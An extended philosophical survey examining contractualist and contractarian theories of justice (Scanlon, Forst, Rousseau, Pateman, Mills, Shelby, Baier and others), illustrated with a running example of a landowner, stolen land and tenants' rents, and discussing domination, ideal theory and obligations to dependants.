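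If one owner lets nine fields, each yielding 100, to nine tenants on the usual terms, he receives 630. Equal shares would reduce this to 450, so he would lose 180 while each tenant gained 20. If we looked only at amounts and compared him with one tenant at a time, the largest landlord would have the strongest objection. Scanlon could already resist that result because a tenant left with 30 is much worse off than an owner left with 450. He can now add that the owner must be compared with all nine tenants at once.

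This still doesn't settle which baseline to use. If we measure from the present lease, the tenants lose nothing when it continues, so nine of them have no more to complain of than one would. The argument about the rocks also works only when everyone has the same thing at stake. When the stakes are unequal, Scanlon would have to know how many smaller burdens counterbalance a larger one, and he says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

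Another repair is more promising for the tenant. Scanlon now says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. In an old example of his, a technician is in great pain at a television transmitter, and helping him would interrupt a match that many people are watching. The company owes its viewers an uninterrupted broadcast, but the technician's pain undermines that obligation, so the viewers' disappointments are not added up, however many viewers there are. Perhaps the owner's interest in the extra 20 doesn't count for a similar reason if the money comes to him only through a theft. The choice of baseline would then matter less, since a loss of that 20 wouldn't count either.

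But Scanlon concedes that whether an interest is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question". He sees no circularity as long as contractualism can itself answer it, and he accepts that it may not always be able to. Contractualism can partly answer it in the case of the seized field, by arguing that nobody could accept a rule letting thieves and their heirs keep what they take. In the case of the good-faith buyer, the question of relevance is as open as that of the baseline was.

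The revision may even worsen the problem of who judges. Scanlon relies more than before on people's reasons for wanting security, and he grants that judgements about these reasons can be less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. He looked for some reassurance in the fact that each person might need an organ one day and be asked for one the next, which would make the conflict partly one between two interests of the same person and let anyone consider it from both sides. He decides that this isn't quite enough, because someone who legislates for everybody takes away an option that others could reasonably prefer. Even this limited reassurance is missing with land, because an owner's son on a settled estate runs little risk of becoming a tenant, whereas anyone can fall ill. People who expect to remain in one position all their lives may honestly misjudge how much security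 matters in the other.

Scanlon thinks the unclarity might count in his theory's favour, because it forces people to state the reasons behind common judgements and defend the importance they give those reasons. An owner would have to explain why his security matters more than his tenant's. Scanlon also argues that where people need a norm and have none, a person should not only do the right thing but also help to establish the norm, for instance by saying publicly that it is needed and that he will comply. By this standard, an owner who privately charges a fair rent has done only part of what he owes. If he announced it, tenants elsewhere would learn that other terms were possible.

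### Forst's right to justification

None of this lets the tenant make the owner answer her. Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, starts from that problem in *The Right to Justification*, where he argues that every person has a basic right to demand reasons for the norms and institutions she lives under. Scanlon cites him as sharing the idea that justification must be between people, since Forst requires reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reasons are reciprocal if nobody claims what he denies to others, or assumes that others share his interests and convictions. They are general if they hold for everyone affected.

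Forst differs from Scanlon mainly in which question he asks first. He holds that the first question of justice is about power, so we should ask who decides, and who can call whom to account, before we ask who should get how much. In the tenant's case, the question of how owners and tenants settle rents comes before the choice between 30 and 50. On this view, a kind owner who sets the rent at 50 on his own treats her unjustly because she had no say in it, even though her share is good.

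Reciprocity helps with the baseline in some cases. An heir who wants to keep land his grandfather seized would have to let the tenants seize it back and keep it. He won't accept that, so his claim fails without any appeal to a theory of fair shares. A good-faith buyer's claim is harder to reject. He claims that whoever buys land honestly may keep it, and he is willing to extend the same right to his tenants, even though they have no money to buy land. Forst could answer that the tenants may reject a right they have no real chance of using. But then we have to decide how much of a chance they should have, which again requires weighing one person's objections against another's.

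Forst is more helpful on adapted expectations. He thinks that power works largely through the reasons people come to accept, so tenants who believe the owner is entitled to 70 are under his power even when he threatens nobody, and their agreement is part of what needs explaining. But to tell a bad justification that people accept from a good one, Forst must ask whether the reasons would be reciprocal and general if people examined them properly, and someone has to do the examining. Here he does no better than Scanlon, whose test also does not depend on what people happen to accept.

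The advantage of Forst's approach is that it leads to practical measures. If tenants have a right to justification, they need somewhere to exercise it, such as a rent tribunal on which they sit or an association that can demand the owner's accounts. People who cannot speak for themselves would need trustees. A discussion among actual tenants may also bring out reasons that an owner or a philosopher would not have thought to list, such as the graves in the field.

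Such a discussion can go badly wrong if it comes too early. A tenant whom the owner can evict will not say much against him at a meeting, and the minutes may then record that nobody objected to 70 and 30. There is a practical reason to deal with power first, because until tenants can object without risking their homes, their silence is poor evidence that the terms are fair. But someone has to pass the rule against eviction, and if the owners control the village council, either they will have to vote for it or somebody will have to overrule them. Forst can explain why the owners owe the tenants that vote, but, like Scanlon, he gives them no reason to cast it if they do not already care about justifying themselves to people with less power.

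## Do contract theories hide the injustices of the societies they describe?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined that political society could have begun with an agreement as hollow as that of tenants who agree because they are afraid to object. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills developed similar models. They argue that most contract theorists describe a society of equals who agreed on its rules, whereas actual societies have kept most of their members subordinate.

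### Rousseau's fraudulent contract

In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau told a hypothetical history in which technical progress leads to private property, property divides the rich from the poor, and the two sides drift into war. The rich, who fear for their possessions, propose laws and a government that will protect everybody, and the poor agree. In *The domination contract*, Mills (2013) quotes Rousseau's verdict that the new institutions "transformed a skillful usurpation into an irrevocable right".

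Such laws can treat everyone alike and still favour the rich. Suppose a landowner can burn his tenant's house, which would cost her 20, and she can burn his barn, which would cost him 30. Under Nash's rule, he would get 65 per cent of the harvest and she would get 35. A law against arson binds them both equally, but her threat was the more damaging one, so losing it reduces her share to 30. The constable who protects her house will also guard the field the owner's family stole. But she may well vote for the law, because she wants to sleep safely and the owner has said nothing about rents.

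A contractarian could say that both the rich and the poor are better off than they would be in a war. But the poor in Rousseau's story compare the new laws only with the fighting. In Mills's reading, they would have refused the laws if they had understood what the laws would do to them.

Seven years later, in *The Social Contract*, Rousseau described the agreement people ought to make instead. Philosophers have paid far more attention to this second contract. Mills checked three anthologies and three encyclopedia essays on contract theory and found no mention of the fraudulent one.

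### The sexual contract

Contract theory supposedly helped overthrow patriarchy. Kings had claimed to rule their subjects as fathers rule their children, and Locke and others replied that political authority needs the consent of free and equal men. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman argues that these theorists ended the rule of fathers over sons but kept the rule of men over women. Locke separated political power from household power, which he based on marriage. Men could then be equal citizens in public while each commanded a wife at home, and few people saw this arrangement as political because the household counted as private.

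In *What can social contracts do and what can radical democrats do without them?*, Lee explains why consent matters so much in Pateman's argument. Women had no part in the original agreement, but marriage required their consent. If men had taken wives by force, nobody could have called the society free. A wife's consent therefore made her subordination look like a use of her own freedom.

Pateman is mainly concerned with contracts over what she calls property in the person. On this view, an employee owns her abilities and trades the use of them for a wage. But she cannot separate her abilities from herself, so her employer acquires the right to tell her what to do.

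### The racial contract

Pateman's book inspired Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997). Mills imagines an agreement among people who count as white to treat one another as full persons and everybody else as "subpersons" with fewer rights or none. This agreement stands for a long series of actual events, including the seizure of Native American and Australian land, African slavery and European colonial rule. The French online magazine La Vie des idées (2023) recalls the book's epigraph, a saying among Black Americans that when white people say "justice" they mean "just us".

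In Pateman's contract, husbands need the consent of the women they subordinate, while the signatories of Mills's contract do not care whether anyone else consents. The tenant's family has experienced something like both. Nobody asked her grandparents before taking their field, but the tenant herself has signed a lease, which the owner can cite as evidence that she consented.

### What the two books claim

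Pateman and Mills both make a historical claim about who was left out, a descriptive claim about how domination lasts, and a moral judgement about that domination. A reader can accept one of these without the others.

The historical claim has the strongest support. Mills notes that all the major contract theorists, with the partial exception of Hobbes, regarded women as inferior to men. Even Kant, from whom contractualists take the idea of respect for persons, thought women could only be "passive citizens". In *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017), Mills adds that in 1919 the "Anglo-Saxon nations" vetoed Japan's proposal to include racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. A contractualist today can accept all this and say that earlier theorists applied a sound theory to too few people.

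Mills argues that domination lasts in large part because of what people avoid finding out. White settlers in German South West Africa demanded that it take the testimony of seven Africans to outweigh that of one white person. A race riot in Tulsa, Oklahoma, killed as many as 300 people in 1921. When a white researcher looked for the official records in 1970, they had vanished, and Black survivors would show him their photographs only if he kept their names secret. People can also forget without any threat. The sociologist Thomas Shapiro interviewed white Americans who listed the money their parents had given them and soon afterwards described themselves as self-made.

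It is less clear what the idea of a contract adds to these facts. Susan Moller Okin doubted that tracing male power to an agreement among men helped anyone understand it. Sally Haslanger, in *Comments on Charles Mills*, is unsure whether Mills means his model as an account of domination or mainly as a tool for criticizing other philosophers. Mills replies to such objections that the contract is a metaphor for the fact that people created these hierarchies, and that explaining the causes is a task for social scientists.

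That is a reasonable defence, but Mills also says that the powerful shape society by acting together, which need not be true. In the earlier example of custom, the 70 to 30 division spread among owners who never consulted one another. The metaphor fits the original seizure of the land much better than the rents that followed.

An agreement to subordinate others is wrong only if they are entitled to better treatment, and Mills takes that premise from Kantian contractualism, not from the domination contract. When he considers the objection that liberal values are themselves suspect, he lists several, including moral equality, autonomy and voting rights, and remarks that they sound "pretty good to me". He therefore accuses contract theorists of failing to apply their principles, not of holding the wrong ones.

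### Ideal theory as ideology

In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), which he later included in *Black Rights/White Wrongs*, Mills tries to explain why philosophers of justice write so little about domination. He blames the habit of starting with ideal theory, as Rawls did. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The point of ethics is to guide what people do and to make them and the world better.
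2. All theorists abstract, which means leaving some features out. Some also idealise, which means describing people or institutions as better than they are.
3. An idealised model of something is a good guide to it only if the thing comes close to the ideal.
4. Actual societies are nowhere near the ideal, since most people have lived under some form of oppression.
5. Theorists who rely on idealised models therefore leave out what anyone would need to know in order to reduce injustice.
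6. This omission serves the interests of middle- and upper-class white men, who are heavily over-represented among professional philosophers and whose experience comes closest to the ideal.

Mills concludes that ideal theory is an ideology, a distorted set of ideas that reflects the experience of a privileged group and helps preserve its position.

Mills takes the distinction between abstracting and idealising from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. "Patriarchy" is an abstraction because it leaves out nearly everything about any particular household, but Mills thinks it refers to something real. A picture of society as free exchange among equals also leaves out detail, but it adds an equality that does not exist. He illustrates the third premise with two surfaces. Someone studying a smooth, Teflon-coated plane in a vacuum can treat it as frictionless with little error. If the plane is cracked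 and covered in Velcro, she has to examine the actual surface.

According to Mills, ideal theorists typically imagine individuals who stand outside any hierarchy and have abilities that few real people have had the chance to develop. They say little about past oppression. They assume that families, markets and courts work as they should, that little besides personal bias stops people from understanding their society, and often that everyone obeys just rules. In the landowner's village, they would imagine a tenant who knows what farmers elsewhere earn, a court that would have believed her grandparents, and an owner who obeys its rulings.

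The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is more convincing for some purposes than for others. Explaining the village's rents as the result of free exchange is probably wrong. But Rawls used his picture of a just society as a standard, not as an explanation of how existing societies work. Equal shares can be a sensible goal for the village even if it is far from reaching them.

Mills's criticism of Rawls therefore also depends on the claim that philosophers concentrate on ideal societies and never get round to actual ones. He has good evidence for this. A five-volume collection of 88 articles on Rawls, published in 1999, contains one about race, and a companion to Rawls of nearly 600 pages, published in 2014, has a page and a half on the subject. Rawls himself did not work out what racial justice would require in the roughly thirty years he lived after publishing *A Theory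 of Justice*.

The sixth premise matters only for the charge of ideology, because a method can be unhelpful whoever benefits from it. Walters, in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, explains that for this charge to hold, the ideas must be distorted and must help to maintain domination. Mills thinks, without alleging a conspiracy, that comfortable people are less likely to notice the gap between the ideal and the actual, and have less reason to look for another method. This is plausible, but the fact that a group benefits from an idea does not show why its members believe it. For example, a landowner may benefit from his tenants' poor schooling without having played any part in it.

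### Is the method to blame?

A reader can accept the whole argument of *The Racial Contract* and still see no reason to give up ideal theory. Philosophers may have neglected race because of who they were and what interested them, rather than because they began by describing a just society.

One of Mills's own examples suggests that readers can overlook injustices that a theory already covers. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), made the correction of past injustice one of his three principles of justice in property. Readers could have applied this principle to slavery and the seizure of Native American land without adding anything to his theory, but for decades few of them discussed reparations. Walters reports that 18 publications citing the book mentioned the word between 1974 and 1984, 31 in the next decade, 78 in the one after that, and 293 between 2004 and 2014. Some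 of the increase may reflect a growing literature, but the principle had been in the book from the start, so its readers' concerns probably changed.

Rawls's work provides similar evidence. He wrote some nonideal theory, which drops the assumption of a just society, on civil disobedience, conscientious refusal and "outlaw states", but none of it dealt with race or compensation for racial injustice.

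Mills could fall back on the weaker claim that ideal theory gives philosophers who would rather not discuss race a respectable reason to put it off. He sometimes says no more than this himself, as when he calls the ideal-theory framework a "major contributory factor", alongside the overwhelming whiteness of the profession. The example of Nozick does not count against the weaker claim.

### A contract that starts from injustice

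Mills wants to keep the contract and change where it starts. He calls this a division of labour between Pateman and Okin. Pateman's model supplies the facts about domination, and Okin's use of the original position supplies a way of judging them. Mills sets out the contrast between the two kinds of contract in a long table, from which these rows come in shortened form:

| | Mainstream contract | Domination contract |
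|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A state of nature or an original position | A society that is already unjust |
| Parties | Individuals | Members of dominant and subordinate groups |
| Economic exchange | Usually benefits both sides | Usually exploits one side |
| Obstacles to understanding | Individual bias and short-term self-interest | Group interests and the ideas of the dominant group |
| Goal | To create a just society | To reinforce unjust institutions |

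The contract in the right-hand column describes the society that needs correcting, and nobody is supposed to endorse it. The parties behind the veil learn about this contract and then, still acting out of self-interest, choose principles for dismantling it.

*The domination contract* sets out this method but does not list principles. In their 2007 book *Contract and Domination*, Pateman and Mills use a nonideal contract to argue for reparations to Black Americans.

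In the landowner's village, the parties would know that one group of families seized land from another two generations ago. Suppose they also know that the courts usually believed the families who took it, and that today's owners will resist losing anything. They would still not know whether they represented an owner, a tenant or someone who had bought a field in good faith.

They would presumably ban eviction at will, as people applying Scanlon's test would. But because they do not expect owners to comply, they would also want someone other than the owners to enforce the ban.

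The parties in Mills's revision would also have reason to change the rules of evidence. If the courts ignored people who had lost their land, the lack of any record of a theft is weak evidence that none took place. A party who may represent the tenant would want the owner to show how his family got the field, at least in districts where seizures were common. Rawls's parties, who know no local history and assume everyone will comply with the principles they choose, would be unlikely to think of this rule. This seems to be the clearest gain from Mills's revision.

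Compensation is harder to derive. Suppose two equally poor tenants each receive 30, and only one comes from a family that lost its land. A court can take 20 a year from an owner who gained from the seizure. If all the money goes to the tenant whose family lost its land, the two will have 50 and 30, and if they share it, each will have 40. A cautious party who could be either tenant will want them to share it. Although she knows about the theft, she helps the poor in much the way Rawls's parties would.

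A cautious party would like full repayment even less. On the figures used earlier, the tenant's family lost 1,800 over forty years. If the tenant and the owner divided each harvest equally and he then paid her 20 a year from his half, he would need 90 years to clear the debt. Until then she would have 70 a year and he would have 30, so a party who might represent the owner's grandchild would probably refuse. The parties have some reason to favour restitution, because people are less likely to seize land if they expect their heirs to lose it, but that is mainly a reason to penalise future thefts.

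Mills can answer that he asks the parties for principles of correction, so they cannot simply distribute the money according to need. But then the idea that past wrongs create debts comes from the task he gives them and not from their self-interest. This matters less where most descendants of the people wronged are still poor, since payments based on need and payments based on restitution would go to many of the same people. It would matter a great deal to the tenant if she had made money in town, because she would then have a claim to restitution but not one based on need.

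### Why Pateman refuses the repair

Although Pateman wrote a book with Mills, she does not want to save contract theory. According to Lee, she regards Rawls's theory as a sanitised version of a tradition that subordinated women and nonwhite people. She also argues that the story of an original agreement cannot explain obedience to a state, because obeying a state is too unlike keeping an everyday promise.

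Pateman's main objection concerns ordinary contracts, such as those for marriage and employment, in which one party agrees to put herself under the other's direction. Better terms do not change that. Suppose the tenant's lease gives her 50, but lets the owner decide what she plants, when she works and who may visit her. She gets a fair share of the harvest but is still under the owner's direction. Pateman thinks people have a better chance of combining free agreement with equality without contracts. The tenants in the village might, for instance, own the fields together and settle the work at meetings where everyone has a vote.

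Mills thinks Pateman has generalised from one branch of contract theory. She mostly uses "contract" for the Hobbesian or libertarian view that social life consists of contracts "all the way down". By contrast, the parties in Rawls's original position do not sell anything or put themselves under anyone's command.

Mills is right about the original position, but people living under the principles chosen there would still sign leases and take jobs, and Pateman's worry applies to those agreements. A contractualist can respond by forbidding certain terms, since the tenant has good grounds to object to the owner's control over her visitors and her working day. If contractualists forbade every clause that puts one person under another's command, Pateman might have little left to object to.

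Lee traces the disagreement between Mills and Pateman to their politics. Mills is closer to progressive liberalism and wants everyone to have the moral standing that liberals have promised. Pateman is closer to participatory democracy and wants people to govern themselves in their economic lives too. Lee thinks radical democrats need both approaches.

### Shelby's Rawlsian answer

Tommie Shelby, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks Rawls's existing principles can deal with much racial injustice. In a 2004 article that Mills quotes at length, he relies on fair equality of opportunity, part of Rawls's second principle. It requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

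Shelby observes that past racism has left Native Americans and African Americans disproportionately in the lowest classes. A society that gave everyone fair opportunity would have to remove much of this disadvantage. He expects this to require considerable redistribution of wealth, wider access to education and jobs, and strong measures against discrimination in employment, housing and lending. He adds that some people might then reconsider their demands for reparations.

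Under this principle, a village is unjust if the owner's son is almost certain to have his own farm and the tenant's equally able daughter is almost certain not to. We can judge this without knowing how the son's family got its land.

Mills replies that Rawls never used the principle in this way, although he had several chances to. In his last book, Rawls said he had left out race and gender because he was mainly concerned with ideal theory, and he tentatively suggested dealing with them through a special form of the difference principle. This shows that Rawls and Shelby saw the matter differently, but Shelby could still be right, because an author can overlook what follows from his own principles.

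Mills's better reply is that correcting a wrong is a different task from distributing goods fairly in a just society. Rawls granted that his principles might "no longer hold" under unjust conditions. Mills also cites Samuel Freeman, who judges that preferential treatment for disadvantaged minorities is not part of fair equality of opportunity and may be incompatible with it.

Suppose a farm in the village becomes vacant. Shelby's principle seems to support opening it to everyone on equal terms, provided the tenant's daughter has had the same schooling and access to credit as the owner's son. If she has not, the village must decide whether to reserve the farm for a family that lost its land. Rawls's principle describes the opportunities she should have had, but it does not settle whether the village may favour her now because she lacked them.

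Equal opportunities for the next generation would not repay any of the 1,800 either. Shelby is fairly cautious here, since he says the principle would "mitigate, if not correct" disadvantages based on race. He and Mills disagree partly about what racial justice requires. If it means that nobody still suffers because of past racism, Shelby's principle covers a large part of it. But Mills thinks it also means settling debts, which would require something more even after the disadvantages have gone.

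### Can nonideal theory be ideological too?

Walters applies Mills's argument to nonideal theory itself. Nonideal theorists often insist that proposals be feasible and that reform be gradual. Walters objects that these requirements exclude more radical proposals before anyone has considered them.

His example is Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government*, a book about the unaccountable power of employers. Anderson describes four ways to give workers more freedom and equality: making it easier to quit, placing legal limits on employers, giving workers constitutional rights, and giving them a say in how the firm is run. Walters broadly agrees with her, but a revolutionary would object that all four leave capitalism in place. If capitalism is the cause of the problem, a method that allows only such reforms hides the cause and helps preserve it. Similarly, a village reformer who considers only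 what the owners might accept this year could raise the tenants' share from 30 to 35 without asking whether the owners should have the land.

Walters builds on an earlier critique by the philosopher Matthew Adams, who traces the turn against ideal theory to capitalist and managerial attitudes in universities. People with these attitudes are suspicious of work that has no direct practical value. Adams's explanation has the same weakness as Mills's sixth premise, because a belief can suit university managers and still be true.

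The charge that nonideal theorists exclude radical aims does not fit Mills very well. He hopes that people will eventually abolish race and gender as social categories, which would be a large change and not an obviously feasible one. He stays within liberalism, partly because he wants to persuade philosophers who already accept it, and Walters's revolutionary might find that suspicious. But a theorist can start from an actual injustice without limiting how far reform should go.

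Walters also thinks the whole debate about method has become a way of putting off questions about injustice. He recommends moving back and forth between ideal and nonideal theory, without a fixed rule for when to use each. For the village, that might mean asking what a just system of landholding would be while also finding out who can still testify about the seizure.

Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, criticizes the abstractions that Mills recommends. She suspects that he pays too little attention to how power affects whose experiences and interests count. Even the category "the tenants" can mislead in this way. A tenants' association may collect complaints only from the men who sign the leases and overlook their wives and hired labourers, who work the same fields. Mills grants that the class, sexual and racial contracts each miss some forms of domination, and he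 wants to combine them. But someone would still have to decide when the combined description was complete, and the labourers might have no part in that decision.

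## What do the powerful owe people who depend on them?

A landowner's labourers can at least refuse to bring in the harvest, but a tenant too ill to work has nothing to withhold, and neither does her baby. If moral rules are terms that people accept because each can help or hurt the others, it is hard to see why the landowner would owe the tenant or her baby anything.

### People with nothing to offer

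Hume, in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, thought that humanity, though not justice, would require us to be gentle with rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. They could own nothing without our permission. He saw our relation to animals this way, and he observed that Europeans had been tempted to see the people they called Indians the same way, and had then abandoned humanity as well as justice. Judging by his own example, gentleness does little to protect people who can claim nothing as a right.

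Gauthier's theory leaves out people who cannot contribute. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, notes that Gauthier would sooner doubt our moral convictions than give up the theory. Cook adds that Gauthier may just be honest about how people behave, given how little most of us do for the very poor and the severely disabled. But other people's neglect does not settle what the owner owes the ill tenant.

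Rawls leaves people out for a different reason, which is to simplify the problem of justice. He first considers only "normal and fully cooperating members of society", who have no unusual and costly medical needs, and leaves everyone else for later. A party behind the veil of ignorance therefore knows that she represents someone fit to work, and has no reason to insure against a disability that would prevent a person from ever working.

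Eggers points out that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so nobody is excluded merely because she cannot consent. A theorist can imagine a baby agreeing as easily as an owner, but it is harder to give the other parties a reason to want the baby's agreement.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that Rawls's picture also leaves out the people who look after dependants. Suppose the ill tenant's sister farms the next field and adds 60 to its harvest, so Nash's rule gives her 30. If she spends half her time nursing the tenant and adds only 30, she gets 15, and two people have to live on it. Kittay thought the wider society should support carers so that they can care for others without ruining themselves. She called this principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after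 the baby. The baby repays neither of them, so the arrangement is not an exchange between two parties.

*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) discusses an objection by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks contract theorists confuse the people who choose the principles with the people the principles are for. Someone who cannot follow an argument about justice can still suffer injustice. Nussbaum would begin with outcomes. She lists capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, to play and to form attachments, and holds that a just society must secure them for everybody up to a threshold. The ill tenant's claim then does not depend on what she adds to the harvest. But somebody has to write the list and set the thresholds. Nussbaum hopes that people with quite different outlooks could all endorse the list, but people who cannot take part in a contract cannot endorse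 a list either.

Nussbaum also traces the exclusion to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when, she says, disabled people were not included in society. Silvers and Francis doubt this. Samuel Johnson was blind in one eye, deaf in one ear and at times too depressed to leave his bed, and his contemporaries treated him as a brilliant man with some oddities. Silvers and Francis think the segregation Nussbaum describes fits the nineteenth century better. If so, the early contract theorists may not have meant to leave disabled people out.

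### Trustees and other repairs

The obvious repair is to let someone speak for those who cannot. The contractualist Nicholas Southwood proposes trustees who may reject a principle on behalf of the person they represent. Nussbaum objects that trustees have interests of their own. If the ill tenant's sister represents her when the village divides its grain, the two may be competing for the same sacks. Silvers and Francis regard this worry as fundamental, because nobody can tell whether the trustee has betrayed the ill woman's interests without some independent way of knowing what they are.

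Cook objects instead that a trustee makes the dependant's interests count without giving her the standing of an equal. He makes a similar complaint about Stark (2007), who argues that a modified version of Rawls's theory can handle many of these claims. As Cook describes it, the parties first choose principles of distribution for people who can cooperate, and later, when they settle constitutional matters, guarantee a social minimum to those who cannot. The ill tenant gets support because she is needy, while the difference principle applies only to her neighbours. This complaint is serious when the dependant is an adult who could speak for herself if people took the trouble to listen. It matters much less for a newborn, who needs food and protection first.

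Other theorists set a lower requirement for being included in the contract. Peter Vanderschraaf points out that most people are productive at some times and dependent at others, so even self-interested parties could agree to support one another through the bad years. A tenant who earns 30 in nine years out of ten, and nothing in the tenth, could accept 27 every year instead. This argument covers people who are temporarily ill, but not those who will never be able to work.

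Cook would include everyone who can share a goal. A small child who helps an adult put away toys cannot make a contract, but the two adjust to and come to rely on each other. He thinks such sharing can create duties, and he gives the child full standing. He accepts that this leaves out people in a persistent vegetative state and many animals. It also seems to leave out newborn babies, to whom most people think we owe a great deal.

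Silvers and Francis trace the problem to bargaining rather than to the social contract itself. They describe the contract as a project for building trust, in which people need not repay a benefit to the person who gave it. Disabled people who cannot bargain can still trust others and be trusted. When a stronger person honours a weaker person's trust, everyone else has more reason to think that people are dependable. If the owner keeps the ill tenant fed through the winter, her neighbours may become readier to lend one another seed, and her trust will have helped the village. Silvers and Francis think this gives dependants an active part, whereas care and capabilities theories treat them mainly as recipients.

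In *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, a summary of his book *The Disabled Contract*, Beaudry is not persuaded. In the book he calls theirs the best contractarian argument for counting people with severe intellectual disabilities as contributors. But he concludes that recent attempts to repair contract theory either fail to give these people a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent. The village example partly supports him. If the neighbours already trusted one another completely, the ill tenant's trust would add nothing, but her claim to food would be just as strong.

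### Baier on trust and contract

Silvers and Francis took much of their account of trust from Annette Baier, who drew a more radical conclusion from it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she argued that once philosophers take women, servants and former slaves seriously as moral subjects, they must move voluntary agreement from the centre of morality to its edge.

Annette Baier sees a contract as a device for strangers of roughly equal power who do not much trust each other. It states exactly what each must do and what happens if he fails, which keeps the risk small on both sides and suits merchants. But an infant cannot agree to anything, and a patient does not know enough about surgery to write the terms of her operation. For much of history, wives and servants had little left to promise. Parents do not feed a baby in return for support in old age. If they learned that the child would die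 within ten years, they would owe it just as much care until then.

A contractualist can answer Baier, as they can answer Pateman and Mills, that wives and servants should have been equals all along. Baier grants the importance of what Kant, Rawls and others wrote about relations between equals, but she denies that equal power is desirable in every relation. Young children should not have as much power as adults, and the dying cannot have as much as those who nurse them. A moral code for equals is of little use to people who spend their days with those who have more power than they do, or less, and at worst, she writes, it is "an offensive pretense of equality as a substitute for its actuality".

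Baier suspects that philosophers overlooked all this because most of the great moral theorists were men who had few dealings with women as adults. Like Mills's explanation of ideal theory, this may explain why they overlooked it, but it doesn't show that what they overlooked would refute any of them.

Annette Baier describes trust as a relation with three terms, in which one person trusts another with something she values. She leaves him some discretion over how to look after it and counts on his good will. Counting on good will distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Discretion is useful because nobody can foresee everything. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it back if he finds the mailbox sealed. Discretion also makes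 trust dangerous, since someone who abuses it can pass off the harm as an honest mistake.

### Would the relation survive the truth?

Trust is not always good. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, mentions firms that make exploitation more palatable with a show of paternal concern. This friendliness may keep workers from noticing the exploitation for a long time. Even members of a death squad can trust one another. Baier judges whether a relation is decent by asking what each side relies on to keep the other trusting or trustworthy, and whether the relation could survive if both sides knew this.

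On this test, a relation of trust is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance. For example, a husband may leave the children in his wife's care and rely on her fear that he would cut off her money. Once she realises this, a woman of normal pride will look for ways to escape the threat, perhaps by using the discretion he has given her. Or the wife may be raising the children in ways he would hate and relying on him not to notice. Once he knows that, he will pay more attention. But if they rely on each other's love and concern for the children, learning this will probably not weaken those feelings.

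A good parent passes Baier's test fairly easily. The child relies on her parents' love, or at least on their pride in her, and they rely on her affection. A baby cannot apply the test, but Baier is satisfied if the relation could pass it in principle. Small deceptions are harder to judge. A father who hides bitter medicine in jam relies on his daughter's ignorance, since she would spit it out if she knew. He fails the test if it is applied strictly. But Baier allows some reliance on ignorance, as when citizens leave national security to officials who keep secrets. One could also ask whether the daughter will mind when she grows up. She probably won't mind the jam, but she might never forgive a father who hid an inheritance from her.

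Suppose a cook has run her master's kitchen for twenty years. If he relies on her pride in her work and her liking for the household, he can tell her so and little will change. If he relies on her fear of being dismissed without a reference, something is wrong. But she most likely knows about the threat already and stays because she has nowhere else to go, so the relation survives even though both of them know what he relies on. It still fails Baier's first version of the test, in which she says that a decent relation need not depend on successful threats. It passes her more general version, because that version works only if the weaker party can act on what she learns.

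The general version of Baier's test also fails to protect a cook who is proud to hear how much her master counts on her devotion. Baier expects people to become less servile when they learn that someone is relying on their servility. She admits that this assumes a normal degree of self-assertion, and that otherwise "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". Long subordination can wear down self-assertion. Scanlon's generic reasons protect such a person better.

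The test works better for the stolen field. If the owner relies on the tenant not knowing that his family took the land from hers, their relation fails the test, however generous the lease, and nobody has to choose a baseline first. But Baier gives little guidance on what the owner owes the tenant once she knows. Baier offers more guidance to the weaker party, who may be justified in breaking trust, and even deserve praise for it, when the relation is corrupt. The cook who fears dismissal may be justified in secretly looking for another job while assuring her master that she is content.

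An early reader objected that Baier had returned to contract theory by judging relations by what both sides could openly accept. She answered that parties to a contract spell out the services they will exchange, while she asks only whether each side's reasons for relying on the other could be known, without assuming that the two have equal power or needs. She worried more that she had looked at only two people at a time, because whether a cook can safely trust her master also depends on other employers, other servants and the courts.

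### Where the stronger party's responsibility comes from

People often depend on someone whom they do not trust and who may never have asked to be responsible for them. Several philosophers hold that this person is responsible for them anyway, though they disagree about why.

The Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup thinks the obligation to people who depend on us comes from the fact that people are in one another's power. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956), he observes that we never deal with another person without holding some part of her life in our hands, whether only a passing mood or how well her whole life goes. That power brings an unspoken demand to use it for her good. The demand is one-sided, because Løgstrup thinks that someone who has received his own life as a gift cannot insist on getting anything back. It extends to anyone whose life we happen to affect.

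The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas bases responsibility on meeting another person face to face. Vogel, in *Jewish Philosophies After Heidegger*, explains that Levinas finds in the face a command not to murder, which reaches a person before he can reflect and makes him ashamed of putting himself first. The other person commands like a master even if she is destitute. This responsibility towards the person at hand has no limit, and Levinas even says that each of us is more responsible for the other than she is for herself. Feeney (2023), in *A Levinasian Critique of Feminist Theories of Vulnerability*, contrasts him with Martha Fineman, who also starts from the vulnerable body but concludes that the state should build institutions to protect everyone. For Levinas, responsibility comes before any state, and the responsible person may ask for nothing in return.

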